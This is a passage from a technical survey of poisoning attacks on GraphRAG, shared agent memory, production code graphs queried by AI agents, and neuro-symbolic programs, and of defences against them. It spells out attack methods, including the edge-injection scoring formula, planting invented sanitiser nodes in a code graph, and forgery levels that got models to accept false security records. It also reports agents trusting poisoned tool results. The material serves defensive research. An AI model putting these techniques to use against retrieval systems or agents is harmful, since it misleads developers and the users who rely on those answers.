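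The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the planted relations listed a different rule as applicable rather than giving a different number, so they did not contradict anything in the table.

The provenance filter was the most useful of the three, but it needs careful tuning. It also lowers the rank of passages that only one of LightRAG's search methods finds, and a variant of this down-ranking step cut accuracy on clean questions by 32 points.

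### How planted facts got past the filter

A few attacks succeeded even though the filter had removed every planted passage. When LightRAG merges documents, a language model writes a description of each entity and relation from all the documents that mention it. The description does not record which document each claim came from, so the filter cannot remove the false part. The thesis examined everything the model received for two such questions, three times each, and found the false claim in the descriptions every time but never in the passages.

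The filter also failed to exclude a genuine document. The operator's manifest omitted a real 2026 amendment to the building regulations, so the filter should have hidden it. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when the manifest included it. The filter did no harm in this test only because it failed to hide the amendment.

The remedy is to check the manifest before building the graph. The operator would then have to add genuine amendments promptly, because the system would have no record of them until then.

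The thesis also tested attacks designed with knowledge of each defence, and none did better than the original attack. But the attacker wrote each text once and could not revise it after seeing how the defence responded, and none of these attacks was designed to exploit the descriptions.

Checking documents on entry does not protect the data that the software derives from them. According to *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026), typical GraphRAG systems store community summaries in plain files and ranking scores in unprotected caches, and check neither for tampering. An insider could therefore alter a summary without changing any source document.

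A provenance check can also fail when every record the model reads is authentic. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs that several AI agents share as memory. In the paper's example, an agent must send money to whichever of two authors was born first. An attacker with permission to write to the graph adds six edges, which push an unrelated but genuine passage to the top of the results. The agent then pays the wrong author, although it has read no false statement.

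The attack exploits the way HippoRAG 2 ranks passages. The system gives a score to each entity in the question and lets that score flow along the edges to other nodes. A new edge diverts part of the flow to a node that the attacker chooses:

added score ≈ (1 − α) × π × W / (W + S)

Here π is the score of the entity in the question, W is the weight of the new edge, S is the total weight of the entity's existing edges, and α is the share of the score that returns to the question's entities at each step. With α = 0.5, π = 0.4, W = 1 and S = 4, the edge adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.04. If the attacker's chosen passage had a score of 0.03, its new score of 0.07 would let it replace the lowest-ranked passage in the results if that passage had a score of 0.06.

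Discarding any retrieved record close to an untrusted edge made retrieval worse. The correct record remained in the results for only 17% of attacked questions, compared with 50% without this filter, because the attacker had attached the edges next to the victim's own records.

Fei and colleagues propose instead that an edge should affect the ranking only if it touches a record belonging to the writer who added it. They tested this on Graphiti, a memory system that can rank facts by how often writers mention them. An attacker who resubmitted some of the victim's own facts made 70% of 66 correct answers wrong. With the rule in place, all but one of the 66 stayed correct. An attacker can still gain influence by adding records, but those records' own scores limit that influence, and each record carries its writer's name.

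### Checking the reasoning one hop at a time

The failed filters take no account of the chain of facts behind an answer. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues designed HoG-GRAG (Hop-wise Guard for GraphRAG) to check that chain before the system answers. If a user asks how to detect the technique that Stuxnet uses, it works as follows:

1. It splits the question into hops: "Which technique does Stuxnet use?" and "How can staff detect that technique?"
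2. A small language model answers the first question from the retrieved part of the graph, listing every answer that the evidence supports.
3. If there is exactly one answer, HoG-GRAG inserts it into the next question. If there is none, or more than one, it flags the hop as a sign of poisoning.
4. To repair a hop with no answer, it searches the whole graph. To repair a hop with several, it tries the first and saves the others.
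5. If a later hop has no answer anywhere, it backtracks to the last saved alternative, discards the evidence gathered since then, and continues from there. With no alternative saved, it returns to the previous hop and searches the whole graph again.
6. Once the chain is complete, it gives the answering model only the evidence for that chain. If the last hop has several answers, it picks the one whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for earlier hops.

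Suppose an attacker plants the claim that Stuxnet uses an invented technique. The graph has no detection method for that technique, so the second hop fails and HoG-GRAG backtracks to DLL injection, the true answer. In the GragPoison example, however, the attacker chose process hollowing, and the graph does have a detection method for it. HoG-GRAG would flag the two competing answers to the first question, but because both lead to complete chains, it would not backtrack and would keep whichever answer the small model listed first.

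If only the false answer appears, nothing is flagged. In one failed case, poisoned text replaced the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl with the Rose Bowl as the game a football coach had won. The system then found a stadium for the Rose Bowl, and the chain of reasoning looked sound.

The tests used LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG with two sets of general-knowledge questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each pairing of system and question set, the researchers selected 300 questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. HoG-GRAG flagged 71% to 83% of them, mostly because a hop had no answer. It also wrongly flagged 6% to 9% of questions without poison.

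Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report that the repair recovered the correct answer in 61% to 85% of cases. These percentages appear to be based on only the flagged questions, not all 300. For example, the reported 72.58% equals 180 out of 248, and no whole number out of 300 gives that figure. The questions that HoG-GRAG did not flag kept their wrong answers, so the overall recovery rate was lower.

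| System and questions | Flagged, out of 300 | Recovered | Share of flagged | Share of all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 248 | 180 | 73% | 60% |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 239 | 202 | 85% | 67% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 232 | 162 | 70% | 54% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 212 | 130 | 61% | 43% |

Recovering 43% to 67% of the answers is still a large improvement on the simpler defences. When the researchers reworded the questions instead, the attack succeeded on 90% to 100% of them.

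### When attacks are rare

Half of the questions in these tests were poisoned, but in normal use the share would probably be tiny. With GraphRAG on MuSiQue, HoG-GRAG flagged 82.67% of poisoned questions and 7.67% of clean ones. At those rates, if one question in 1,000 were poisoned, it would flag an average of 0.83 poisoned questions and about 77 clean ones per 1,000, so only one alarm in 94 would be real.

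Staff could not investigate that many false alarms, but they do not need to, because HoG-GRAG attempts the repair automatically. The main drawback is extra computation, about three to four additional calls to a small language model per question. After the process, 97.7% to 99% of clean answers were still correct.

The few correct answers that HoG-GRAG spoils matter when attacks are rare. For GraphRAG on MuSiQue, five of the 300 clean questions ended with a wrong answer. If one question in 1,000 were poisoned, HoG-GRAG would spoil about 17 correct answers per 1,000 questions and fix 0.6 poisoned ones. It would fix more answers than it spoiled only if more than about 2.7% of questions were poisoned.

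Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues found that the losses were not statistically significant, and some may be variation between runs. But they tested only clean questions that the system already answered correctly, so the test could reveal losses but not gains. An operator might still accept these losses where a planted error would do far more harm than an accidental one. Otherwise, it would make more sense to turn on the repair only for subjects that appear to be under attack.

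### When the true fact is gone

HoG-GRAG relies on the true facts still being in the graph. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues justify this by noting that earlier attacks "inject adversarial edges but do not remove benign ones". That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who can only add documents, but wrong if the attacker can edit existing ones.

In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changing 32 to 60 words left only 14% to 35% of the original edges, depending on the document and the system. HoG-GRAG would probably detect that many chains had broken, but searching the whole graph could not recover facts that were no longer in it. Swapping two part numbers in a maintenance manual is even harder to detect, because each hop then returns exactly one answer and nothing would trigger a flag in HoG-GRAG.

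These predictions are based on HoG-GRAG's design. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues cite the text-editing attacks but tested HoG-GRAG only against planted text, and no published study appears to have tested it on edited documents.

The published tests were favourable in other ways too. Every question had two hops, and the datasets supplied the correct way to split it. In live use, software would have to split the question itself, and a mistake could cause a false alarm or misdirect the repair.

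The researchers also did not test HoG-GRAG against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would choose a false relation that leads into a complete chain, as GragPoison can already do. For the last hop, the attacker could word the false relation to support the previous hop too, which would help it win the comparison of overlapping evidence.

### Training the model to expect corruption

Fei, Fei and colleagues, whose group also studied shared agent memories, present a defence against deleted edges in *DMI-RAG*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They assume an attacker who can insert, delete and relabel a fixed share of a graph's edges, and they retrain the language model to cope with the corrupted graph. One model produces corrupted versions of the graph, and the main model learns to prefer answers based on the clean version and to recognise damaged structure.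 As the main model improves, the first model learns to produce more confusing corruptions. Training takes three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 high-end processors.

With 30% of the edges corrupted, the share of HotpotQA questions answered exactly right fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. The best rival method's score fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 29.9%. A model with ordinary training lost almost half its accuracy.

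These figures are averages over a graph with widespread damage. Most attackers could not change 30% of a large graph and would not need to. The poster cites evidence that five to ten planted triples per question can be enough, but it gives no success rate for an attacker who targets a few answers. Training also cannot restore a private fact that the attacker has deleted.

Fei and colleagues tested three attackers with full knowledge of the defence. They report that the system detected these attackers' corruptions at least as often as random ones, which they take as evidence of strength. That conclusion is doubtful because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on random corruption, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do no worse. The attacks may simply have been weak, as early attacks on GNN defences were until Mujkanovic and colleagues designed better ones. The poster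 reports detection rates for these attackers but not how many answers they changed.

### Voting over separate passages

Some defences for plain RAG come with a proof of robustness. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has a language model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. As with voting among separately trained models, a planted passage can affect only one group's vote.

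Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and treats each as a group. Seven give the correct answer, one gives a wrong answer and two give none. If an attacker plants two passages that displace correct ones and support the same wrong answer, the vote becomes 5 to 3. A third makes it a 4 to 4 tie, and the guarantee no longer holds. Real answers are harder to count because one answer can have several names, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", so RobustRAG needs special methods for combining text.

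Newer defences for plain RAG also depend on the pattern of the retrieved passages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that look like outliers in a language model's internal representation. It resisted attackers who knew the whole method. However, its guarantee requires most of the retrieved passages to be genuine, and it assumes that the attacker cannot query the filtering model. An attacker could break that majority on an obscure subject, where few genuine documents exist. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters of similar passages, so it works less well when the search returns only a few poisoned ones. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack that uses a single document.

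RobustRAG's guarantee does not apply to GraphRAG, because merging the documents into one graph breaks the isolation between them. One planted report about Stuxnet can alter the description of Stuxnet, add a relation, and change the summary of the community that contains both. If the system retrieves ten such items and the report has influenced six of them, that one document could get six of the ten votes. In the DMI-RAG experiments, where the attacker changed 30% of the edges, RobustRAG lost 30.7% of its accuracy, about the same as the best competing defence without a provable guarantee.

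An operator could restore the isolation by dividing the documents into groups, building a separate graph from each group and taking a vote among the answers the graphs produce. Each planted document would then affect only one vote. But the answer about detecting Stuxnet's technique depends on both a report and a manual, and with ten groups chosen at random, the two would end up in the same graph only one time in ten. In the other nine cases, no graph would contain the whole chain, and the system could not connect the two documents, which is what GraphRAG was designed to do.

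## False records in a production code graph used by AI agents

The attackers in the previous two sections mostly planted text that software then turned into graph entries. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied an attacker who writes false entries directly into the database, in this case a graph of software code in production use. They call this Oracle Poisoning because AI agents treat the graph as an oracle and do not question its answers.

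### The graph and its shared login

A code graph records how the parts of a company's software are connected. Its nodes stand for functions, classes, packages and projects, and its edges record which function calls which, which project depends on which package, and where programs send their logs. The graph in this study held about 42 million nodes in a Neo4j database. A developer can ask an AI agent whether a function is safe, and the agent looks up the relevant nodes instead of reading the code.

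The agents reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An agent sends a query in Cypher, Neo4j's query language, and an MCP server runs it and returns every matching record, including any false ones. This makes an attack easier than in GraphRAG, where a planted relation has to outrank the true one. The filter that Xi and colleagues tried against ROAR does not help here, because it detects facts that fit badly in an embedding space, and this system has no embeddings.

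Because the agents' tools shared one database login, anyone who could query the graph could also change it. Programs on a cloud machine may inherit a user's saved credentials, so an outsider who runs a program there could have the same access as an employee. Changing the code is much harder because other developers review each change and the version history records its author. A change to the graph bypasses both controls and misleads every agent that asks about the affected function until someone removes it.

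Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five preconditions for the attack:

1. Agents query a structured store of data.
2. The attacker can write to it, commonly because tools share one login.
3. Individual entries carry no provenance.
4. Agents treat query results as true.
5. Nothing checks the entries against the authoritative source, which here is the code.

All five still held when the researchers rechecked the system after their tests. From public documentation, they judged that the code-search product Sourcegraph, with its assistant Cody, also meets all five. They rated three code-analysis products, Semgrep, CodeQL and JetBrains Qodana, as less exposed. They did not attack any of these products.

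### Three invented nodes

In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form, such as a search box, and a careless program runs them. One protection is a sanitiser, a function that makes the input harmless before it reaches the database. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added three function nodes to the production graph and linked them in a chain of calls:

ProcessUserRequest → ValidateAndSanitizeInput → ExecuteDatabaseQuery

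The code contained no such sanitiser. Before the attack, an agent found no record of the first function and replied that it could not confirm any sanitisation. Afterwards, it followed the chain and concluded that the risk of SQL injection "appears to be mitigated". As in the hospital example, the agent reasoned validly from a false premise.

In a follow-up, the agent also searched the team's work items (records of planned and finished tasks) and found no mention of the sanitiser. It kept its conclusion, explaining that "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

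This test was easier for the attacker than a real case would be. The attacker had also invented the first function, so the graph held nothing that contradicted the false chain. A developer would normally ask about a function that exists, and the graph might already show that function calling the database directly. The agent would then see one path with a sanitiser and one without. An attacker with write access could delete the edge for the direct call, but the study did not test this.

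Four other scenarios used invented nodes. In one, the attacker added a package with the version number 99.0.1, and the agent recommended it as the latest release. In the other three, the attacker hid a malicious library two steps down a chain of dependencies, made security logs sent to the attacker appear to reach the company, and presented insecure code as an established pattern. The five scenarios used 19 nodes in all, which the researchers deleted afterwards. The three nodes in the sanitiser case made up 0.000007% of the graph.

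### False properties on a real node

In the sixth scenario, the attacker edits the properties of an existing function without adding anything to the graph. The attacker records that the function's database queries are parameterised (a standard protection against SQL injection), that its sanitisation follows guidance from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and that the security team reviewed it. The function's node came from the normal import process, so checking its origin would find nothing wrong. Only a record of who last changed each property would reveal the attack.

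Three models accepted the false properties in all 89 valid trials. They still accepted them in 88 of 89 trials when also shown an earlier snapshot that recorded the queries as not parameterised and the function as unreviewed. A genuine repair would produce the same two snapshots, so comparing them gave little reason to reject the false properties.

The evidence for this scenario is weaker than the evidence for invented nodes. These trials presented the properties as text in a prompt, and a check with real tool use had only ten trials per model. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also state that they modified no production data, so they apparently never ran this scenario on the production graph.

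### Nine models and one yes-or-no question

The researchers ran the main evaluation outside the production system. They gave each model a tool for querying a code graph, asked whether SQL injection was mitigated in a function, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief reason. The tool ignored the model's query and always returned the same three false records. They ran 30 trials on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269.

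A fixed response could hide differences in how models search, so the researchers repeated the test with a live Neo4j database that held the false records. Eight models again accepted the claim every time. In each version of the test, raters first scored six of the 30 answers from the ninth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as mixed. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues reclassified all six from the main test as acceptance because each was a yes with caveats that did not question the data. Under the stricter scoring, which does not count mixed answers as acceptance, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 80% of trials.

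Models accepted the false package just as often, in all 270 trials. Three models accepted the insecure code patterns in only 0% to 20% of trials, because they recognised the patterns as bad practice whatever the graph contained. General knowledge can help a model reject bad advice, but the model cannot use it to check whether a particular company's function calls a sanitiser.

The wording of the question strongly affected how often models accepted the false record. When the researchers asked three models to analyse the function's security instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, acceptance fell to 3% for Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hedged more, which isn't the same as detecting the false record, but a developer would still get less false reassurance. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say yes-or-no questions are the most common agent queries but give no usage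 figures.

The 100% result is less surprising than it sounds because each model had one tool, no way to check the tool's output, and an instruction to answer yes or no. A human reviewer with the same records might well have said yes too, but the study had no human comparison. It shows that the models did not raise doubts about their source unprompted, but not that they are more easily misled than people. The study also covered only one production deployment, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

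No published study appears to have repeated the experiments, on the same models or on newer ones. The nearest independent test is *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), which altered the results that data-analysis agents received from their tools but left the underlying tables correct. In one case, the altered result attached the highest revenue, $450,000, to the wrong store. Across three agent frameworks running a GPT model, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, from 92–99% on clean results. On numerical tasks in one framework, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 100% to 32% and Sonnet 4.6 from 100% to 68%. Unlike the agents in the code-graph test, these agents had a chance to catch the error, because they could reread the original tables, which held at most 12 rows.

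### The attacker's skill and the form of delivery

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues varied the quality of the forgery and delivered it either as a tool result or as text in the prompt. Each cell below gives the acceptance rate for the tool result, then for the prompt text.

| Quality of the false record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: a suspicious name such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
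| Basic: a plausible name but, for example, the wrong file extension | 32% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 15% / 0% |
| Competent: correct naming and a reference to OWASP | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Expert: false reviews, audits and penetration tests as well | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The study labels the tool results as strictly scored, but under strict scoring the figure for Sonnet 4.6 at the competent level should be 80%. An attacker who can query the graph needs little skill to reach the competent level, because they can copy the graph's naming conventions.

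GPT-5.1 showed the sharpest contrast, accepting the claim in none of the 30 trials where the record came as text and in all 30 where it came from a tool. The researchers attribute this entirely to the form of delivery, but the prompts also differed in wording, and the text results were sensitive to small changes. In separate text trials, GPT-5.1 accepted the claim in all 20 trials where the function names began with "SecurityTest_V2_" and in none of the 20 where they did not. The researchers describe this prefix as a mild cue for scepticism, yet every model whose acceptance rate changed accepted the claim more often with the prefix.

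In a further 160 trials, Sonnet 4.6 always accepted the claim when it came in a user's message or as structured data from a tool, but only 75% of the time when it came as plain text from a tool. Tool delivery therefore does not make every model more likely to accept a claim. An operator should still test an agent with data in the form it will receive in use, because a test with pasted text could have made GPT-5.1 look immune.

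### Removing write access

The simplest defence is to give the agents' tools a read-only database login. This removes the second precondition for anyone who attacks through the tools. It works with any model, raises no false alarms and may require changing only one setting. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues do not report testing it, but tools with a read-only login cannot write to the database.

The restriction on writing has to be in the database. Neo4j Labs publishes an MCP server with a read-only mode that blocks write queries, but before version 0.6.0 an attacker could bypass it by calling certain procedures from an add-on library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35402* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw low in severity. The new version has stricter checks, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, warns that only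 limiting the permissions of the server's database login can guarantee what the server does. Neo4j also recommends a read-only database user.

Giving agents a read-only login does not prevent all false records, because administrators and the software that imports new code can still write to the graph. The import software needs write access to keep the graph up to date. Neo4j's *Structure Is Not Security* (2026), a conference talk about agents that use a graph as memory, demonstrates poisoning through the software that extracts entries from text, and describes the database as the wrong place to look for a defence. Agents with a legitimate reason to write also need a separate login, ideally one that can change only certain kinds of record.

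### Checking against the code

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool, which searched the source code and reported that the sanitiser did not exist. With only the graph, all three had accepted its false claim that the sanitiser existed in every trial. With both tools, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted it in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials. The models most often pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. The samples are small, so two out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

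The code search succeeded where the search of work items failed, probably because a missing function is stronger evidence than a missing work item. A team may forget to record a task, but a function that runs must exist in the code. A second source is therefore useful only if it would certainly contain the fact if the fact were true. The search tool in the test also gave a clear "not found", while a real one might return several functions with similar names.

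The second source must also be independent of the first. Tao and Yin tested this on 24 tasks, each run twice. Agents that had received false data either started again from scratch or reviewed their earlier work. When the second set of evidence was clean, restarting gave the right answer in 48 of 48 runs and reviewing in 47 of 48. When it was also corrupted, both methods failed in every run. An agent that queries a poisoned graph again has the same problem, because the false record is still there.

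To defeat a check against the code, the attacker would have to plant a matching file in the code repository, where other developers review changes. This would make the attack considerably harder. The researchers did not test the check on altered properties. An agent could read the function's code to see whether its queries are parameterised, but it would have to check the review records to verify a claim that the security team reviewed the function.

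The operator could also run such checks without an agent. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose flagging any change to a security property that has no matching change in the code or work items, though they have not tested this. Since software generated the graph from the code, the operator could also regenerate part of the graph and compare the two versions. The false sanitiser would be missing from the new one. This would not help if the attacker had compromised the import software.

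### History, warnings and self-doubt

Keeping old versions of the graph helps only against invented nodes. When agents saw an earlier snapshot that lacked the invented sanitiser, they flagged the sanitiser as recently created and suspicious. The study gives no trial counts for this result. It also gives no false positive rate, which matters because developers add genuine functions all the time. With changed properties, as described above, the snapshots made almost no difference.

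Logging every write would let staff look for odd patterns, such as a security property that changed during an interactive session rather than a scheduled import. But they would see the problem only after the change, and agents could give wrong answers in the meantime.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that warnings in the agent's instructions had no measurable effect, but they provide no table of results. The models acknowledged an instruction to verify all tool responses but still accepted the false record. In a test with only one tool, they had no way to verify it.

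The researchers also asked models to reconsider their answers. When asked in general terms to look for unreliable data, Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts in 100% of trials with poisoned data, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. The rates were the same with clean data, so the doubts did not help identify the false records.

A more specific question, which named the sanitiser and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it, made the models reverse their conclusion in 97% to 100% of trials with real tool use. The study presents this as an effective defence but reports no trials with clean data, so the models might have doubted a genuine function just as readily when asked the same question. An operator would also need to know which record to ask about, and one who already suspected a function could look for it in the code.

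Asking a model without special training to judge the danger did no better in a related setting. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious tools that behave well for several calls and cause harm only at the final step. Rules based on suspicious text also failed. A trained detector let through 4.2% of harmful final actions and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones, but its overall score fell from 84 to 57 out of 100 on unfamiliar kinds of cases. In Oracle Poisoning the tool itself works correctly, so a detector that looks for inconsistent tool behaviour would have even less to find.

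### Signed provenance

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that every node carry a signed record linking its current state to the import or code change that produced it. An attacker who altered a property would break the link, because only the import software would hold the key to sign the new state. The broken link would reveal property changes that graph history misses. Nobody has tested this proposal against Oracle Poisoning, but AURA's encrypted tags, described in the previous section, similarly let a graph's owner discard every false fact.

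In the proposal, the server would flag unsigned entries to the agent. Withholding them would be safer, because the models readily ignored warnings. The operator would also have to sign all 42 million existing nodes, and any false record already in the graph would get a valid signature unless someone first checked the graph against the code.

A signature shows where a record came from, not whether it is true. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signatures stop a compromised server from forging tool calls, but that a call an agent makes after reading a malicious response still gets a valid signature. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) signs a receipt for each tool call, including a digital fingerprint of the output, and provides no way to sign text from untrusted sources as if it were verified. Such a receipt could help an investigator afterwards by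 proving that the graph returned the false sanitiser, but it would not show that the sanitiser was false.

### Information-flow control

All these defences try to keep false records out or to recognise them. Information-flow control instead limits what an agent can do after reading data that someone might have tampered with. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES, which they designed mainly against prompt injection. It works in three steps:

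1. Each piece of data gets a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted".
2. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the label of the least trusted one.
3. Before any consequential action, such as sending money or changing a file, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

The model plays no part in the check, so an attacker cannot get around the rule by manipulating the model. To keep one untrusted document from blocking everything that follows, FIDES can store the document where the main model cannot read it and have a second model, which has no tools, extract what the task needs.

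On a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 prompt injections succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded with the label checks on. But the checks made the agent less useful. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 99% of the banking tasks and FIDES with checks completed 53%, partly because many tasks involved following instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. FIDES did better with a stronger model, o1.

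The guarantee depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, and the false sanitiser would pass every check under that label. Current products have similar defaults. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's agent software, in which any tool without a label counts as trusted. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's MCP server labels files from private repositories as trusted. These defaults make sense against strangers on the internet, but an attacker with a shared login already has access to the trusted systems.

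Costa and colleagues also describe a finer label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. A conclusion drawn from several pieces then gets the union of their lists:

{import software} ∪ {import software, Ana} = {import software, Ana}

A policy could let an agent approve code only if the list names the import software and nobody else, so a record that Ana could have edited would block the approval. With a shared login, however, any user could have written any record, so every list would name everyone and the policy would block every approval. The operator therefore has to restrict write access before these labels become useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise recommends adding labels on top of access controls that give each user and program only the permissions it needs.

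Labels also tend to spread, because once an agent reads one untrusted record, everything it does afterwards is labelled untrusted too. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each action and drops the labels of the rest. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 attack calls, but relying on an estimate gives up the certainty of the original rule. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many methods of tracking labels slow agents down substantially.

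Even with correct labels, FIDES would normally let the agent tell a developer that SQL injection is mitigated. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, though they note that an operator can also check them. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES when the worst outcome is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. That advice is risky for a security review because the developer may rely on the answer and release vulnerable code.

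FIDES allows another exception that works better against prompt injection than against false data. A policy may let an agent act on a yes or no that the second model extracts from untrusted text, since a single word is too short to carry hidden instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the remaining danger as "judgment manipulation", in which false data sways a decision without being phrased as a command. In the sanitiser case, the attacker needs only a false "yes", so an agent that approves code would have to treat even a one-word answer from an untrusted record as untrusted.

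## Logic programs fed by neural networks

The agents in the previous section read facts stored in a database. In a neuro-symbolic program, a neural network produces new facts from each image or recording, so an attacker can plant a false fact without write access to stored records.

### From probabilities to an answer

The standard test problem is adding handwritten digits. For each image, a neural network gives a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. The logic program contains the rules of addition. To find the probability of a sum, it takes every pair of digits that adds up to that sum, multiplies their probabilities and adds the results:

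P(sum = s) = Σ P₁(a) × P₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose the network gives the second image a 0.8 probability of being a 4 and a 0.2 probability of being a 9. An attacker slightly alters the first image, shifting 0.15 of its probability from 3 to 8.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| First image is a 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| First image is an 8 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Sum is 7 (3 + 4) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
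| Sum is 12 (3 + 9 or 8 + 4) | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Sum is 17 (8 + 9) | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The most likely sum changes from 7 to 12, even though 3 and 4 are still the most likely digits. The sum 12 is more likely because two pairs lead to it. An operator who monitored only the most likely digits would not notice the change.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepProbLog as the most popular framework for such programs. Developers can train a DeepProbLog system on images of digits labelled only with their sums, because the training works backwards through the logic to adjust the network. This saves labelling each digit, but it also means the training doesn't check whether the network reads the digits correctly.

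### Constraints that correct errors or spread them

Many researchers expect logic to make these systems harder to fool, because rules can expose impossible outputs. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. If a system classifies a sign as a stop sign without detecting those features, its output is inconsistent with the rule.

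Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, showed that a constraint can also spread an error. In the paper's example, two images show a 1 and a 4, and the system is constrained to answer with two digits between 1 and 4 that add up to 5. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 2. The second image is hard to read, so every digit gets about 0.25, with 4 the highest at 0.251. The system keeps only the pairs that add up to 5 and rescales their probabilities to total 1. It correctly answers (1, 4) with a probability of about 0.9, compared with 0.23 without the constraint.

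An attacker then alters the first image so that the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to 2 and 0.1 to 1. Without the constraint, the system would answer (2, 4), which has one wrong digit. With the constraint, it answers (2, 3), again with a probability of about 0.9, so both digits are wrong even though the attacker changed only the first image.

If the second image were clear, the constraint would instead correct the attacked digit. Suppose the network gave that image 0.97 for 4 and 0.01 for each other digit. After the same attack, (1, 4) would score 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and (2, 3) would score 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. In this example, the network gives 2 nine times the probability of 1 for the attacked image. The constraint corrects the error if the network gives 4 more than nine times the probability of 3 for the clean image. Otherwise, the error spreads to the clean image's digit.

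Forcing a valid answer can also hide an attack. The pair (2, 4) breaks the rule, so a system that checked the network's first choices before applying the constraint could raise an alarm. But this check would miss an attacker who altered both images to read as 2 and 3, because that pair satisfies the rule.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A reasoning shortcut is a way of reaching right answers through wrong symbols. Suppose a car's only rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its developers train its network on images labelled "stop" or "go". A network that reported every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light would still get every decision right, so measuring the accuracy of its decisions would not reveal the error. The error would appear once someone added a rule that used only one of the symbols, such as sounding the horn for pedestrians.

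Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, found that a network had learned a shortcut in Pathfinder, a task that involves tracing paths between dots in an image. The network was supposed to identify the dots and path segments, and the logic program to determine whether the dots were connected. Instead, the network output much the same circuit for every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. Accuracy was 73%, the same as for a purely neural system. An attack that slightly altered the images removed 97% to 99% of that accuracy, compared with 71% for the neural system.

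The shortcut may explain the difference, since the attacker had only one dot to flip, but the study had no version without the shortcut for comparison. Richards and colleagues found the problem by plotting the symbols. This is an advantage of neuro-symbolic systems, because a purely neural system has no such symbols to plot.

In the Delft University of Technology bachelor thesis *The Effect of Adversarial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Schaaf (2025) calculated an upper limit on the risk of shortcuts in DeepProbLog models and found no significant correlation between this limit and accuracy. Backdoor attacks generally raised the limit, and Schaaf suggests using it to detect them. However, ordinary tuning could also raise it, so an operator could not conclude from a high value that someone had attacked the model.

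### Altered images and recordings

In their main experiments, Richards and colleagues compared purely neural systems with systems built in Scallop, a framework similar to DeepProbLog. To save computation, Scallop considers only the k most likely ways of reaching each answer. Both systems in each comparison used the same type of base network, and the attacker knew everything about them, including the rules. The table shows the results for k = 3. The last two columns give the share of the original accuracy lost to the attack.

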